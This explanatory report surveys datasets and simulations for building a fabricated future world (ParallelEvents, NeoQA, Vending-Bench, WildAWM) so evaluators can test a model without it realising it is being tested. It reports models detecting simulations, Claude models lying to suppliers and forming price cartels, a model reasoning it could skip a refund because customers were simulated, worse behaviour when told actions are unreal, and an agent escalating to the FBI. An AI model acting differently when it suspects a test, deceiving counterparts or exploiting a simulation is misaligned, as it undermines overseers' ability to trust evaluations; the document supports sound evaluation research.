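For *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues had GPT-4o write short premises, expand each into a fact sheet of people and places, and turn the sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They had to supply unusual words and a year for each premise to keep the premises from resembling one another. They also had to steer the model away from science fiction. An earlier dataset of invented knowledge had relied heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel, and a request for news from 2028 could easily produce similar scenarios.

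Their invented facts were often less useful than they looked. The researchers generated 7,500 questions about the documents, but only 3,036 remained after they removed exact duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the documents.

An evaluator could use the same blind check by asking the target about the invented 2028 before showing it any documents. Facts it guesses correctly are plausible, but they give it little evidence that time has passed. Facts it could not have guessed are stronger evidence if it believes them, but they are also more likely to make it suspicious. A believable future probably needs many guessable facts and a few unguessable ones, since most of what happens in an office over two years is predictable.

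The dataset's people, places and events are all invented, so its facts don't interact with anything the models learned in training. A fabricated future can't avoid this interaction entirely. A payroll test can use a fictional firm in a fictional town, but the tax authority and the Olympics still have to be real.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found signs that models trained on the documents were learning the collection's overall style as well as its facts. If generated documents have a style that a model can learn, a target might react to that style instead of to the date. As with obscure old headlines, an evaluator could check for this by adding a control set of documents about the same firm, written with the same recipe but dated before the target's cutoff.

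## ParallelEvents, an invented record of events from 2030 to 2035

Unlike a universe context, ParallelEvents records its invented world as separate facts that a program can compare. Jonathan Zheng and colleagues built it for *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, to measure how well models take in new knowledge. They needed events that no model could have seen in training and that wouldn't contradict what models had already learned. An evaluator inventing the year 2028 needs similar events. But Zheng and colleagues weren't trying to conceal a test, and they label every event as fictional in the released data. They measured whether models could answer questions about 2032, which doesn't show whether a model would accept that the year was 2032.

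### Facts as triples

Each fact in ParallelEvents is a triple made of a subject, a relation and an object. An invented storm provides examples of the main types:

- (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots) is an attribute edge, which gives an entity a value such as a number or a date.
- (Typhoon Kael, location, Japan) is a relational edge, which links two entities.
- (Typhoon Kael, has effect, 2032 Okinawa Floods) is a causal edge, a relational edge that records one event causing another.

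The triples form a fact graph, where the entities are points and the relations are lines between them. An evaluator could store a world state in the same way. For the payroll example, it would include (new version, release date, 14 February 2028), (old version, price, $50) and (new version, price, $56). It wouldn't need to include "Monday" or "12%", because a program can calculate both from the stored facts when needed, which keeps them consistent with those facts.

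Triples are less suited to opinions and rumours. A finance manager's suspicion that the supplier is bluffing about the price would be awkward to store as a triple, so an office would probably need some prose as well.

### Inventing events from real ones

Zheng and colleagues started with Wikidata, a free database that stores facts about the real world in this form. They extracted the entries for real events of each type, then had a language model write new entries with the same fields. To invent a consequence, they gave the model the invented event that would cause it and a real example of the type of event they wanted. The model had to include a "has cause" field pointing to the invented event. The prompt for the Okinawa floods would therefore contain Typhoon Kael and a real flood.

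Copying a real entry's fields makes it harder for the model to leave out something basic, such as where a storm struck. But it also limits the invented future to the kinds of event that Wikidata already describes. If an evaluator wanted 2028 to include a new kind of institution, someone would have to design the fields for it.

The researchers also kept existing facts about scheduled events. FIFA has awarded the 2034 World Cup to Saudi Arabia, for example, so an invented version has to take place there. Half the players in the ParallelEvents World Cup are real current players and half have fictional names. Its British general election uses existing parties, but every party leader is fictional. The model was unreliable at inventing vote totals, so people guided those figures to keep them in a realistic range.

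*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of invented news that avoids real people and organisations. The researchers had GPT-4o write timelines of ten events each, and compared every name with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. Before writing each event, the model received all the earlier ones and an up-to-date record of the people and organisations involved. It also proposed several incompatible next events, and the researchers picked one at random, which made the story less likely to follow real news under different names. Writing events in order would suit an invented office, where an announcement in February leads to an invoice in March.

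An option that takes less work is to have software predict future events. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) starts with an existing graph of dated facts and uses a forecasting system to generate plausible later ones. Forecasts are likely to be easy to guess, though, so an evaluator would need to add a few events that are harder to predict.

### Local and global checks

For local consistency, the annotators checked that the facts about each entity fitted together. For example, Typhoon Kael has winds of 130 knots (about 240 km/h), so it can't be a minor storm. Tournament brackets also had to be valid, so a team that lost its quarter-final couldn't appear in the final.

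The global consistency check compared different events, and one of its rules was that no two disasters could share a place and time. This rule is easy to automate, since the dataset's 26 disasters make 325 pairs and a program needs only the place and date of each disaster. It needs exceptions for linked disasters, such as a typhoon and the floods it causes. It also wouldn't detect implausible combinations of other events, such as record World Cup crowds during the invented global economic crisis.

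Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, discarded 26.67% of the events as incoherent, unrealistic or too similar to others, and generated replacements. They also edited 35% of the entities in the accepted events by hand. The most common faults were duplicates (such as repeated coaches), events in the wrong order and invalid brackets. A program could catch most of these, leaving people free to judge whether the events were believable.

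Both annotators reviewed 20% of the events and mostly agreed on which fields needed editing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83. This shows that they applied similar standards, but it doesn't measure how many errors they both missed.

*MQuAKE* (2023), an older dataset, tests whether a model that learns one new fact also changes its answers to related questions. For instance, if the British prime minister changes, so does the answer to who is married to the British prime minister. Part of the dataset, MQuAKE-CF, uses deliberately false facts, such as the UK being in Oceania. Each case has its own false facts, and without a global check, they can conflict with those in other cases.

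Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, counted these conflicts in a set of 3,000 cases. With 100 cases loaded together, 14 had an expected answer that another case's false facts would change. This number rose to 265 with 1,000 cases loaded and 998 with all 3,000, increasing the share of affected cases from 14% to 33%.

The only cases that directly contradicted each other were one that has Nintendo making the Ford Mustang and two that have Fiat making it. Most conflicts appear only when a question connects several facts. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives an example in which one case moves Nigeria to North America and another makes Peter Green a citizen of Nigeria. The first case therefore changes the continent that Green's country is in.

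### Turning the graph into articles

An evaluator has to turn the graph into documents for a target model to read, without introducing new contradictions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 6 to 15 training articles about each event from a list of facts. The largest set has 345 articles and about 350,000 words.

GPT-4.1 then checked each article paragraph by paragraph against the established facts and the rest of the article. It rewrote any paragraph that might be inconsistent and added new facts from the result to the list. Once insurance premiums had risen in September 2032, for example, no other text could say that they had stayed the same.

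The model rewrote 30.89% of the paragraphs, although it had written the articles from the facts. That figure probably overstates the number of real contradictions, because the prompt asked it to fix any potential issue. A mistake in an early article can also spread to all the later ones, because the method treats the first mention of a detail as correct.

These articles would not fool a target, because the prompt forbids quotations and requires the placeholder "[NAME]" for anyone who isn't in the list of facts. These rules do little harm in training data, but a news site that never quotes anyone would look odd.

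Glockner and colleagues used a separate, smaller model to check that each article included the facts chosen for it and left out the others. It confirmed the presence of 98.1% of the facts that should have been there and the absence of 92.2% of those that shouldn't. For most of the remaining 7.8%, it gave no verdict. An evaluator would need the check for absent facts to make sure that documents don't reveal later events. For example, an email from 10 February shouldn't reveal what the supplier announces on the 14th.

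### What the size implies

ParallelEvents has 41 fact graphs and 24,530 entities. The World Cup graph alone has 47,748 new facts, including the names of players' spouses. Building the dataset took about 350 hours. If all of that was human work, it averages about 51 seconds per entity, so most of the checks and corrections must have been quick.

Very few of these facts affect the outcome of an event. Zheng and colleagues put the number at 20 to 50 per event, and their largest experiment used 1,536 facts across all 41 events. An evaluator could therefore check a few dozen important facts closely and generate the background with less care. The background still has to exist, because a target with a search tool might look up a minor detail such as the name of a midfielder's wife.

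The researchers can reuse some of this work by changing the dates. In the paper's example, a hurricane on 4 August 2030 moves to 3 September 2043. That works for a hurricane, but the same 13-year shift would move the World Cup from 2034 to 2047, when none is due. The hurricane's new date also falls on a Thursday instead of a Sunday, so any article that mentioned the weekday would need rewriting. The researchers can also shuffle places, winners and attendance figures to make new events. An evaluator would be wise to do so, since later models may have been trained on the published dataset and could recognise its events.

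The paper reports 1,665 edges in 658 weakly connected components, which are groups of entities linked by some chain of relations, whatever the direction. A group of *n* entities needs at least *n* − 1 edges to connect it, so these edges could connect at most 1,665 + 658 = 2,323 entities, less than a tenth of the 24,530 in the dataset. The reported figures must therefore cover only part of the graph, and the paper doesn't specify which part.

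Even so, with 658 groups averaging about 2.5 edges each, the record seems more like a collection of small stories than a single world. That makes consistency easier, because facts in separate groups have few ways to contradict each other, but it also makes the world less realistic. A real economic crisis in 2032 would affect ticket sales, city budgets and disaster relief, and a target reading widely might notice that documents on those subjects don't mention it. The omission would be weaker evidence of a test than a contradiction would be, since most documents leave out most things.

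### Adding new events and changing old facts

New events generally conflict less with what a model has learned than changes to old facts do. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, drawing on the philosophy of belief revision. Information is easiest to accept when it is unrelated to existing beliefs, because no other beliefs have to change. Changing an old fact usually does require other changes, and it is often unclear which. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

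Zheng and colleagues ask which countries would be most likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship if the UK were in Oceania. England would normally be a contender, and the UK is due to co-host the tournament with Ireland. A model that has learned only that the UK is in Oceania can't infer whether either would still be true. A country's location doesn't always determine where its teams compete, since Australia plays in Asian football competitions. It is also unclear what would happen to the railway tunnel to France. Whoever writes the correct answers faces the same problem, because the altered fact is compatible with many different worlds.

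Typhoon Kael causes no such trouble. Typhoons often hit Okinawa, and nothing in a current model's training data says that one didn't in 2032.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much existing knowledge each dataset disturbs by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the original object of a fact. They compared ParallelEvents with MQuAKE-CF and CounterFact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, another set of false facts, to distinguish real changes in a model's knowledge from superficial changes in wording.

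| Dataset | Pairs that share at least 1,000 pages | Example pair | Pages with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | 38.43% | United Kingdom, Europe | 120,340 |
| CounterFact | 10.16% | Mozambique, Africa | 34,815 |
| ParallelEvents | 0.39% | South Whittier, Los Angeles County | 123 |

South Whittier is a real community that becomes a city in the invented future. Part of the large gap between the datasets comes from how their creators chose the facts. An invented typhoon has no history on Wikipedia, while MQuAKE draws on the most common 20% of entities in its source. The page count also doesn't reflect the content about each pair. Cristiano Ronaldo, born in 1985, would be 49 at the 2034 World Cup, and counting pages would not show that he is too old to play. The annotators had to check the ages of real players separately.

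The direct evidence that such conflicts harm a model's answers is thin. After the researchers altered heavily documented facts, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. The main text describes fine-tuning the model on the altered facts, but the appendix describes putting them in the prompt. The appendix names two facts and gives 42 questions per fact, or 84 in total. Since 15 correct answers out of 84 is 17.86%, the result may rest on those two facts alone. The paper doesn't report how many of the questions the model could answer beforehand.

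In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a Llama model on 100 false facts from the corrected version of MQuAKE. Its accuracy on questions that those facts shouldn't affect fell from 54.13% to 10.04%, but recovered to 52.07% when they added true facts to the training data. Training on false facts can therefore make a model less accurate well beyond the subjects of those facts, at least when the training data includes no true ones.

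Newer models readily follow a document that contradicts what they know. In one setting in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each followed the contradicting document at least 97.6% of the time. Models followed the document less often when it contradicted well-known facts. This was most visible in a Llama model, which followed it only 72% of the time for the best-known facts. A model may also answer from a document that puts the UK in Oceania but still doubt the document and suspect a test.

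*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change. This may be because the training data already contains several conflicting versions of a changeable fact. A fabricated future has to replace many changeable facts, such as who is prime minister and what software costs, so an evaluator should check that the target accepts the new versions.

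### When the model declines to answer

A model may also refuse to discuss the future at all. Across several methods that look up facts in a graph before answering, Llama-3.1-8B declined 72.53% of questions about ParallelEvents and answered only 17.09% correctly. Zheng and colleagues say early in the paper that this happened even when the relevant facts were present, but they report in the results section that the methods often failed to find them, in which case declining was the right response.

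Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better. With all 542 facts from one experiment in its prompt, the same model answered 92.91% of the direct questions correctly, so the 2030s dates did not generally stop it from answering. It did worse on questions that combine several facts (53.47%) and on questions about an event's consequences (29.31%), which the facts don't state and the model had to infer. Across the models tested, methods that supply facts in the prompt led to refusals on 44.13% of the questions about consequences.

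Other evidence suggests that models accept the documents they receive. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models documents about real changes in medicine, law, software and platform rules. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. Those documents were true, and the models may already have known some of the answers, so this is an easier test than giving them documents about an invented 2028.

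Some refusals seem to be a habit from training. When *LLMLagBench* asked a version of Mistral Small 3.2 about events in 2025 without giving it any documents, the model refused to answer nearly all the questions. A target with the same habit might say it knows nothing about 2028 before it opens the staff email.

An evaluator who supplies the future through a search tool should record which documents the target received. If the target declines after reading the supplier's announcement, it may doubt the announcement, but if the search never returned the announcement, the refusal shows only that the search failed. The evaluator should not count either refusal as good behaviour, because the target never reached the choice the test was meant to study. Running the same task with 2026 dates would show how often the target declines anyway.

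Adding more text can make search harder. When Zheng and colleagues let one retrieval method search their generated articles and worked reasoning as well as the bare facts, Llama's overall accuracy fell from about 64% to 54%. A realistic office needs plenty of irrelevant email, so the evaluator has to make sure the important documents are still easy to find.

The researchers' solution was to train the model, which raised its accuracy on questions about consequences to 84%. Their method rewards the model for answering questions about the invented events and for declining questions about anything it hasn't learned. Training examples about events from 2036 onwards give the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2035, so the method wouldn't suit a test of behaviour after the cutoff.

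A gentler remedy is to state outright which information is current. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document under two dates, one before its advice was replaced and one after. Changing the date alone had only a modest effect. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47, though smaller models improved less. In the payroll office, the old $50 price list should have an expiry date of 13 February 2028. Many real price lists have one, so this would also look natural.

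## A simulated vending business set in 2026 and a model that knew the real date

ParallelEvents was complete before any model read it. A world in which a model runs a business for months can't be completed in advance, because nobody knows whom the model will email or what it will order. The world has to supply answers as the model works, each with a date that fits. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a world like this in 2025 to find out whether models stay coherent over long tasks. The model had learned the real date from somewhere else. Andon Labs wasn't looking for date-dependent behaviour, but anyone who is will meet the same obstacle.

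### How the business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong.

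The agent can send and read email, search the web, and check its stock and bank balance. It can't physically operate the machine, so it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to restock it, collect cash and change prices.

Time passes only when the agent acts. Each tool moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, except one that skips to the next day. Every morning the agent learns what the machine sold and whether it has new email. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them, and it gets an email when they do.

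The simulated suppliers are based on real wholesalers. The agent finds their addresses by searching the live web through Perplexity, a commercial search engine, but its emails never reach them. Overnight, the software uses Perplexity to look up what each wholesaler sells, and GPT-4o writes a reply based on those facts and the agent's request. Only emails sent to real addresses get a reply.

The customers are invented. For each product, GPT-4o produces a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The software stores these three numbers and reuses them. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, would cut sales by 15%, to 8.5 a day, in the simplest version of this calculation. The software then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather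 and variety of products, adds random noise, and rounds the result.

Borrowing from the real world means less has to be invented, and real wholesalers' catalogues are realistically messy. But it also mixes data from different years. If the simulation is set in August 2026 but run in September 2025, a supplier's quote reflects 2025 prices, while the reference price comes from what GPT-4o learned before its release in 2024. A year or two of inflation on a can of cola is too small to notice, but a search result dated 2025 is easier to spot.

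The simulated world also lacks responses to some actions that nobody expected the agent to take. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that an order had arrived, failed to restock, and decided to close the business, but the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. The founders recall in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that the model reported this to the FBI as cybercrime and became more agitated when the FBI, which nobody had programmed to reply, didn't answer.

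### What the second version changed

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the emails and simulated purchases. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, each run now covers a full simulated year, and new features include adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. The founders told Latent Space that they had also improved the software around the model and made runs cheaper. Current models reliably last the whole year, while earlier ones often failed within a few months. In a separate mode called Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can email one another.

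A longer run gives an agent more chances to find something wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a conference talk by one of the founders, gives the example of Claude Fable 5 deciding whether to pay a customer's refund. The model reasoned that it could skip the payment because customers were part of the simulation anyway. The example doesn't involve a date, so even a perfect calendar would not have prevented this reasoning.

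### Two dates in one prompt

Andon Labs deliberately set the simulation in the future. When asked why it didn't insert the current date before each run, the company said it wanted to run the identical test on later models. A fixed date in the past would not have worked well either, because later models would know about events after it. A fixed date far enough ahead avoids both problems for a while, though the date used here, 10 August 2026, has now passed.

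The plan failed with GPT-5 because OpenAI's API, the service developers use to send requests to its models, was adding the current date to the prompt. Andon Labs published excerpts of reasoning in which gpt-5-mini, a smaller model in the family, noted that the stated date of 10 August 2026 conflicted with its "system date" of 17 September 2025. The model concluded that it could proceed but should ask the user whether to simulate a start in August 2026.

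In other excerpts, gpt-5-mini wrote that the simulation seemed simplified. It expected suppliers to accept bank details by email and deliver to storage, and "the simulation" to deduct the $2 fee automatically. It treated the fee as a rule of the game, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken the world as real, concluded from the same fee that somebody was stealing from it, and reported this to the FBI.

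Arithmetic shows why one contradiction can have this effect. Suppose three such simplifications are each twice as likely in a simulation as in a real business, so together they multiply the odds of a simulation by eight. A model that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 ends up with a probability of about 0.8%, and has little reason to mention it. If a date conflict first multiplies the odds by 100, the same three details raise the probability from about 9% to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how details that are harmless in a believable world become damaging once the model has a reason for doubt. The model may also start looking for more of them.

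The excerpts are weak evidence for how often this happens. They come from one small model, and Andon Labs did not publish matching runs without the conflict, so gpt-5-mini might have called the suppliers simplified anyway. They also don't show that the model behaved differently afterwards, which was the company's worry.

A target that suspects it is in a simulation may look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in a real office. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that a model behaved worse when it was told outright that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody.

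This complicates a comparison the founders draw in the same interview. In Arena, recent Claude models lied to suppliers and formed price cartels, while OpenAI's models almost never did. OpenAI's models are also the ones known to receive a hidden date. If that date still conflicts with the simulation's, they may be being tested under different conditions from the other models. The hidden date probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gemini models also behaved well and there is no comparable evidence of a hidden date in their prompts.

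### What has happened since

An OpenAI employee replied to Andon Labs, asking whether a new API setting for overriding the date would solve the problem. Andon Labs said it would. The employee promised to consider it seriously but warned that dozens of small extra options would make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again later, it was told that the API team mostly favoured the idea but didn't consider it a high priority. Andon Labs asked for news once more, hoping to include GPT-5 in version 2.

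Others in the discussion doubted that an override would be enough. One pointed out that a provider might run hidden web searches, which would return current results whatever date the developer had set. Another suggested a competition to show in advance which kinds of evaluation will fail this way.

The problem also occurred outside the vending simulation. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) found in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave the current date through the API even when his own system prompt told it only to speak French. In February 2026, a developer whose tests needed a fixed date told four models to behave as though it were 6 February. According to the resulting forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models accepted that date. The fourth model, gpt-5-mini, answered with the real date, 12 February, and its reply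 stated that the system message took priority over the developer's instruction.

The developer wanted to know how well each model would schedule an appointment. Because the prompt contained two dates, the test also measured how each model handled conflicting instructions, and the developer could not separate the two effects.

Newer OpenAI models may accept a stated date more readily, but attaching OpenAI's web search tool can make them use a different one. An August 2026 report, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, describes a user in Bogotá at 10:39 on a Thursday evening. Given that date and time, gpt-5.6-luna correctly said it was Thursday. With the web search tool attached, it said Friday, even though it never ran a search. Attaching the tool had increased the input from 61 tokens to 4,497, and the added text gave the date in UTC, where it was already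 Friday. The developer tried marking the local date as authoritative, repeating it after the user's message and giving the tool the user's time zone, but none of these worked.

Because of that bug, real users in the Americas run into a one-day date conflict every evening, so a target has no reason to treat one as a sign of a test, but a 327-day gap has no such everyday explanation.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 treats the hidden date as a convenience, advising developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no way to override that date as of 5 November 2026. The closest entry, from 30 October, announces periodic reminders of the current time for agents, which are off by default.

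Andon Labs had guessed that the date might be a patch for some safety risk, but a case involving an earlier model suggests a more ordinary motive. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI staff confirmed adding a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system messages. They wanted better answers about recent events without relying on every developer to read the documentation, and they admitted that they should have documented the change.

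### How a hidden date gets in

When an evaluator runs a model on their own computer, the date usually comes from the chat template. Zahran and colleagues examined the templates of six models and found that five read the computer's clock each time they format a request. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, prints 26 July 2024 unless the software passes it another date, so an evaluator who never sets the date can run tests for years with an outdated one.

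The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in a default system message, which disappears when the evaluator supplies one, while the Llama 3.2 template prints the date either way. All six templates also state a knowledge cutoff just before the date, so someone who changes only the date to March 2028 might leave it next to a cutoff of, for example, December 2023. Both dates would be accurate for an old model still in use in 2028, but seeing them together draws attention to the gap.

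When a provider adds the date on its own servers, the evaluator can't read or delete that text. The text may also carry more authority than anything the evaluator writes, because providers train models to put the platform's instructions above the developer's. It can also be wrong. Users of GPT-5.4 reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that the hidden prompt put the model's cutoff in June 2024, although one of them could get news from the model from as late as June 2025 without a search.

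### What the date does to benchmark scores

Two 2026 studies measured how much a hidden date changes results. Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, with 96 questions from each. They used nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and kept everything else identical. The median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was the 6.6% mentioned earlier, but the average was 23.7% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once.

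In a test closer to a safety evaluation, they took 786 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that had all worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date. Under eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% failed. The researchers had picked these prompts because they worked, so many were probably borderline. Refusals of harmless prompts showed no significant change. Still, an evaluator who sees a rare bad action one day may not be able to reproduce it the next, even if nothing but the date has changed.

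Hardly anyone records the date a model was given. Zahran and colleagues audited the eleven evaluation packages and also read 16 conference papers whose models had received the current date automatically. None of the papers states that date, although 13 name the type of graphics processor. On one public leaderboard, the saved prompts for a run on 27 September 2024 contained the date 26 July.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models across 366 dates, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on coding and 7.8 on mathematics. In mathematics the model writes out its working, so a small early change can alter everything after it. The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is bound to be larger than the gap between two dates picked at random, which is about two points.

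As a further check, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1. They couldn't set the model's date, so they ran it once a day from 3 to 9 December 2025. Scores varied by up to four points. They repeated each day's runs and got identical scores in all 42, so the variation very likely came from the date.

Neither study measured suspicion. The questions had nothing to do with time, and a model can change its answer to an algebra problem without forming a view about the year. Rewording the system prompt affected Llama 3.1's accuracy on one benchmark exactly as much as changing the date did, which suggests that models are sensitive to small changes of any kind. These results are a reason to control the date, but they don't show how many models would react as gpt-5-mini did.

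### Finding every date in a test

An evaluator building a fabricated 2028 has to look for dates in at least seven places:

| Where | How a date gets in | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and messages | The evaluator writes it | Copy it from the world state |
| Chat template | It reads the computer's clock | Pass it the invented date, or edit the template |
| Provider's server | The provider adds it out of sight | Find out which date the model follows |
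| Provider's own tools | Text attached to the tool, and live web pages | Use a home-made search tool with stored results |
| Evaluation software | Some packages write dates into their own prompts | Save the finished prompt and search it for dates |
| Models that write tool replies | They may have a hidden date of their own | Tell them the invented date, and search their replies for the real one |
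| Test computer | Clock, file times, security certificates | Set them to match |

The models that write the tool replies are easy to overlook, but they can reveal the real date to the target even if the target's own prompt has no mistakes. For example, a supplier's email written as if it were 2026 may contain a promise to deliver "by the end of 2026" when it is already 2028 in the simulation.

For an open model, the evaluator can print the complete prompt and look for every date in it. Setting the invented date in the template also puts it exactly where the model normally gets the real one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible. That suits a mathematics test, but here it would remove a convincing signal of the invented date.

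With a commercial model, the evaluator can only ask it about the date. The Bogotá report gives a good procedure, in which the evaluator asks for the date with the invented date in the prompt, asks again with the tools attached, and then asks whether the context contains any other date. These questions belong in separate conversations, because asking them during the test would reveal that it is a test. The invented date should be the one the test will use, since a model that accepts a date six days off may not accept one two years off.

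If the model keeps answering with the real date, rewording the prompt probably won't help, since many versions failed in Bogotá. Testing an open model instead gives the evaluator full control over the prompt, but the results may not carry over to the commercial model. The provider's staff could presumably set the date for an internal test, so an outside evaluator might do better to ask for special access than to wait for a public setting.

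Another option is to set the simulation at today's date instead of in the future. Andon Labs now copies the history of a real business, such as its shop in San Francisco, and continues it in simulation. Petersson reports that models then show much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. Because the history is real and ends today, it agrees with the hidden date, but this approach can't show how a model would behave in 2028.

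An evaluator who goes ahead despite the conflict should run the 2028 version and its 2026 control on the same days, so that changes in the hidden date affect both equally. Only the 2028 version would still contradict the hidden date, so a second control could state a wrong date from before the model's cutoff, such as March 2022. If the target behaves just as oddly in that control, it is probably reacting to the contradiction rather than to the future setting.

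## Simulated workplaces whose tools share one stored state

Even if every clock in a test shows March 2028, the tools can still give conflicting information about other facts. In the payroll example, the new price might appear in an invoice, a search result and a chat message, and the target could read them in any order. The target can also cancel the old subscription, after which the account page, the next invoice and the supplier's emails all have to reflect the cancellation.

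A world state can help with both problems if every tool reads it and every action updates it. Two systems take this approach. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, which fills simulated personal computers with weeks of invented activity. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes STATEGEN, a PayPal system that generates conversations between simulated customers and AI agents. Both teams wanted data for training or testing agents. Neither team tried to disguise a date or measured whether a model believed the invented world was real.

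### How one record keeps several tools in agreement

Let S(t) be the state of the world after *t* actions. An action *a* produces the next state:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), a)

When the target calls a tool, the reply *o* depends on the current state and the call:

o = g(S(t), call)

Here f determines what an action changes, and g determines what a tool returns. The tools store no facts themselves, so their outputs can contradict each other only if the record is inconsistent or g produces output that doesn't match it.

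In the payroll example, the supplier's announcement is an action. It makes f add one entry to the state, a price of $56 from 14 February 2028, and put an end date on the old $50 entry. Every later reply draws on those two entries:

| What the target does | What g looks up | What the target reads |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the March invoice | Price in March | $56 |
| Opens the January invoice | Price in January | $50 |
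| Searches for news of the price | Both prices and the date of the change | Up 12% since 14 February |
| Asks a colleague in the chat | Both prices | "It's gone up by six dollars" |

The state has to keep old values. If f replaced $50 with $56, anyone who reopened the January invoice would see a price that didn't exist when the supplier sent it.

Both f and g can be ordinary programs or language models. A program does the same calculation the same way every time, but it can respond only to actions its code covers. In the vending simulation, this is why the complaint to the FBI went unanswered. A language model can respond to almost any action, but it may make something up to do so.

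### A computer filled in one day at a time

WildAWM mostly uses programs, though a language model writes them. Each of its worlds simulates one person's computer, with copies of 15 websites (including Amazon, BBC News and Google Flights), services such as email, chat and a calendar, and a folder of local files. Each website and service has a database that stores what has happened there.

The process starts when a coding agent running the model GLM-5.2 invents a person. The agent first inspects the websites' databases so that the person will buy products and take courses that exist there. It then writes a long description of the person, with an occupation, at least three named contacts, four to eight services, website accounts and at least two storylines that run over several days. Another model rejects anyone whose work, habits or storyline is too close to an existing person's.

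One of the 36 people is Lars Petersen, a 41-year-old audio-visual technician in Minneapolis who is fitting a wall of screens in a sports bar. His six contacts include his wife, the bar's owner, a pastor and a distributor. The description covers how he chooses the screens, schedules the work around televised games and plans his driving.

The agent then plans Lars's life one day at a time. Before planning a day, it reads the earlier plans and inspects the databases and files as they stood at the end of the previous day. On day 0, for example, Lars files a return request for a failed surge protector at a church, with a deadline on day 4. In later plans, he installs the replacement and closes the request in time. Email threads and calendar entries also continue from day to day.

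Reading the previous day's actual state is important because a separate agent carries out each plan and chooses its own wording and times. If the planner had only the previous day's plan, it might have Lars reply to a message that nobody sent.

To carry out a plan, the agent writes a program that adds the day's events to the databases and files. The agent has a shared library of 83 recipes for common events, such as booking a flight or approving a payroll. The flight recipe writes a booking on Google Flights, a confirmation email, an exchange of messages with a travel companion, several calendar entries and a page of notes, with the same confirmation number in all five. It also places the companion's reply 30 to 90 minutes after the message, and updates any calendar placeholder instead of adding a second entry.

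The confirmation number is therefore stored five times, and the copies agree because one program writes them together. This is weaker than having five tools read one entry. If the target cancelled the flight on the website, a real airline would send an email, but this website would send one only if somebody had programmed it to. The day-by-day method gives the target a consistent past, but an evaluator would still have to work out the consequences of whatever the target does next.

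### What a finished day has to pass

WildAWM keeps a day only if it passes five checks:

- A program examines the day's code and rejects names that belong to another invented person's world.
- The code runs twice from the same starting point and must produce identical results. To make this possible, the code may not read the computer's clock, so every timestamp is a fixed value.
- Every database entry and file that the day's code declares must exist.
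- The whole computer starts up, each website account can log in, and its history page displays properly.
- An independent agent compares the result with the plan.

The ban on reading the clock would be especially useful to an evaluator because it keeps the real date out of the invented records. Reserving names across worlds would also help with repeated names like Sarah Chen, although one of the 36 people is called Maya Chen.

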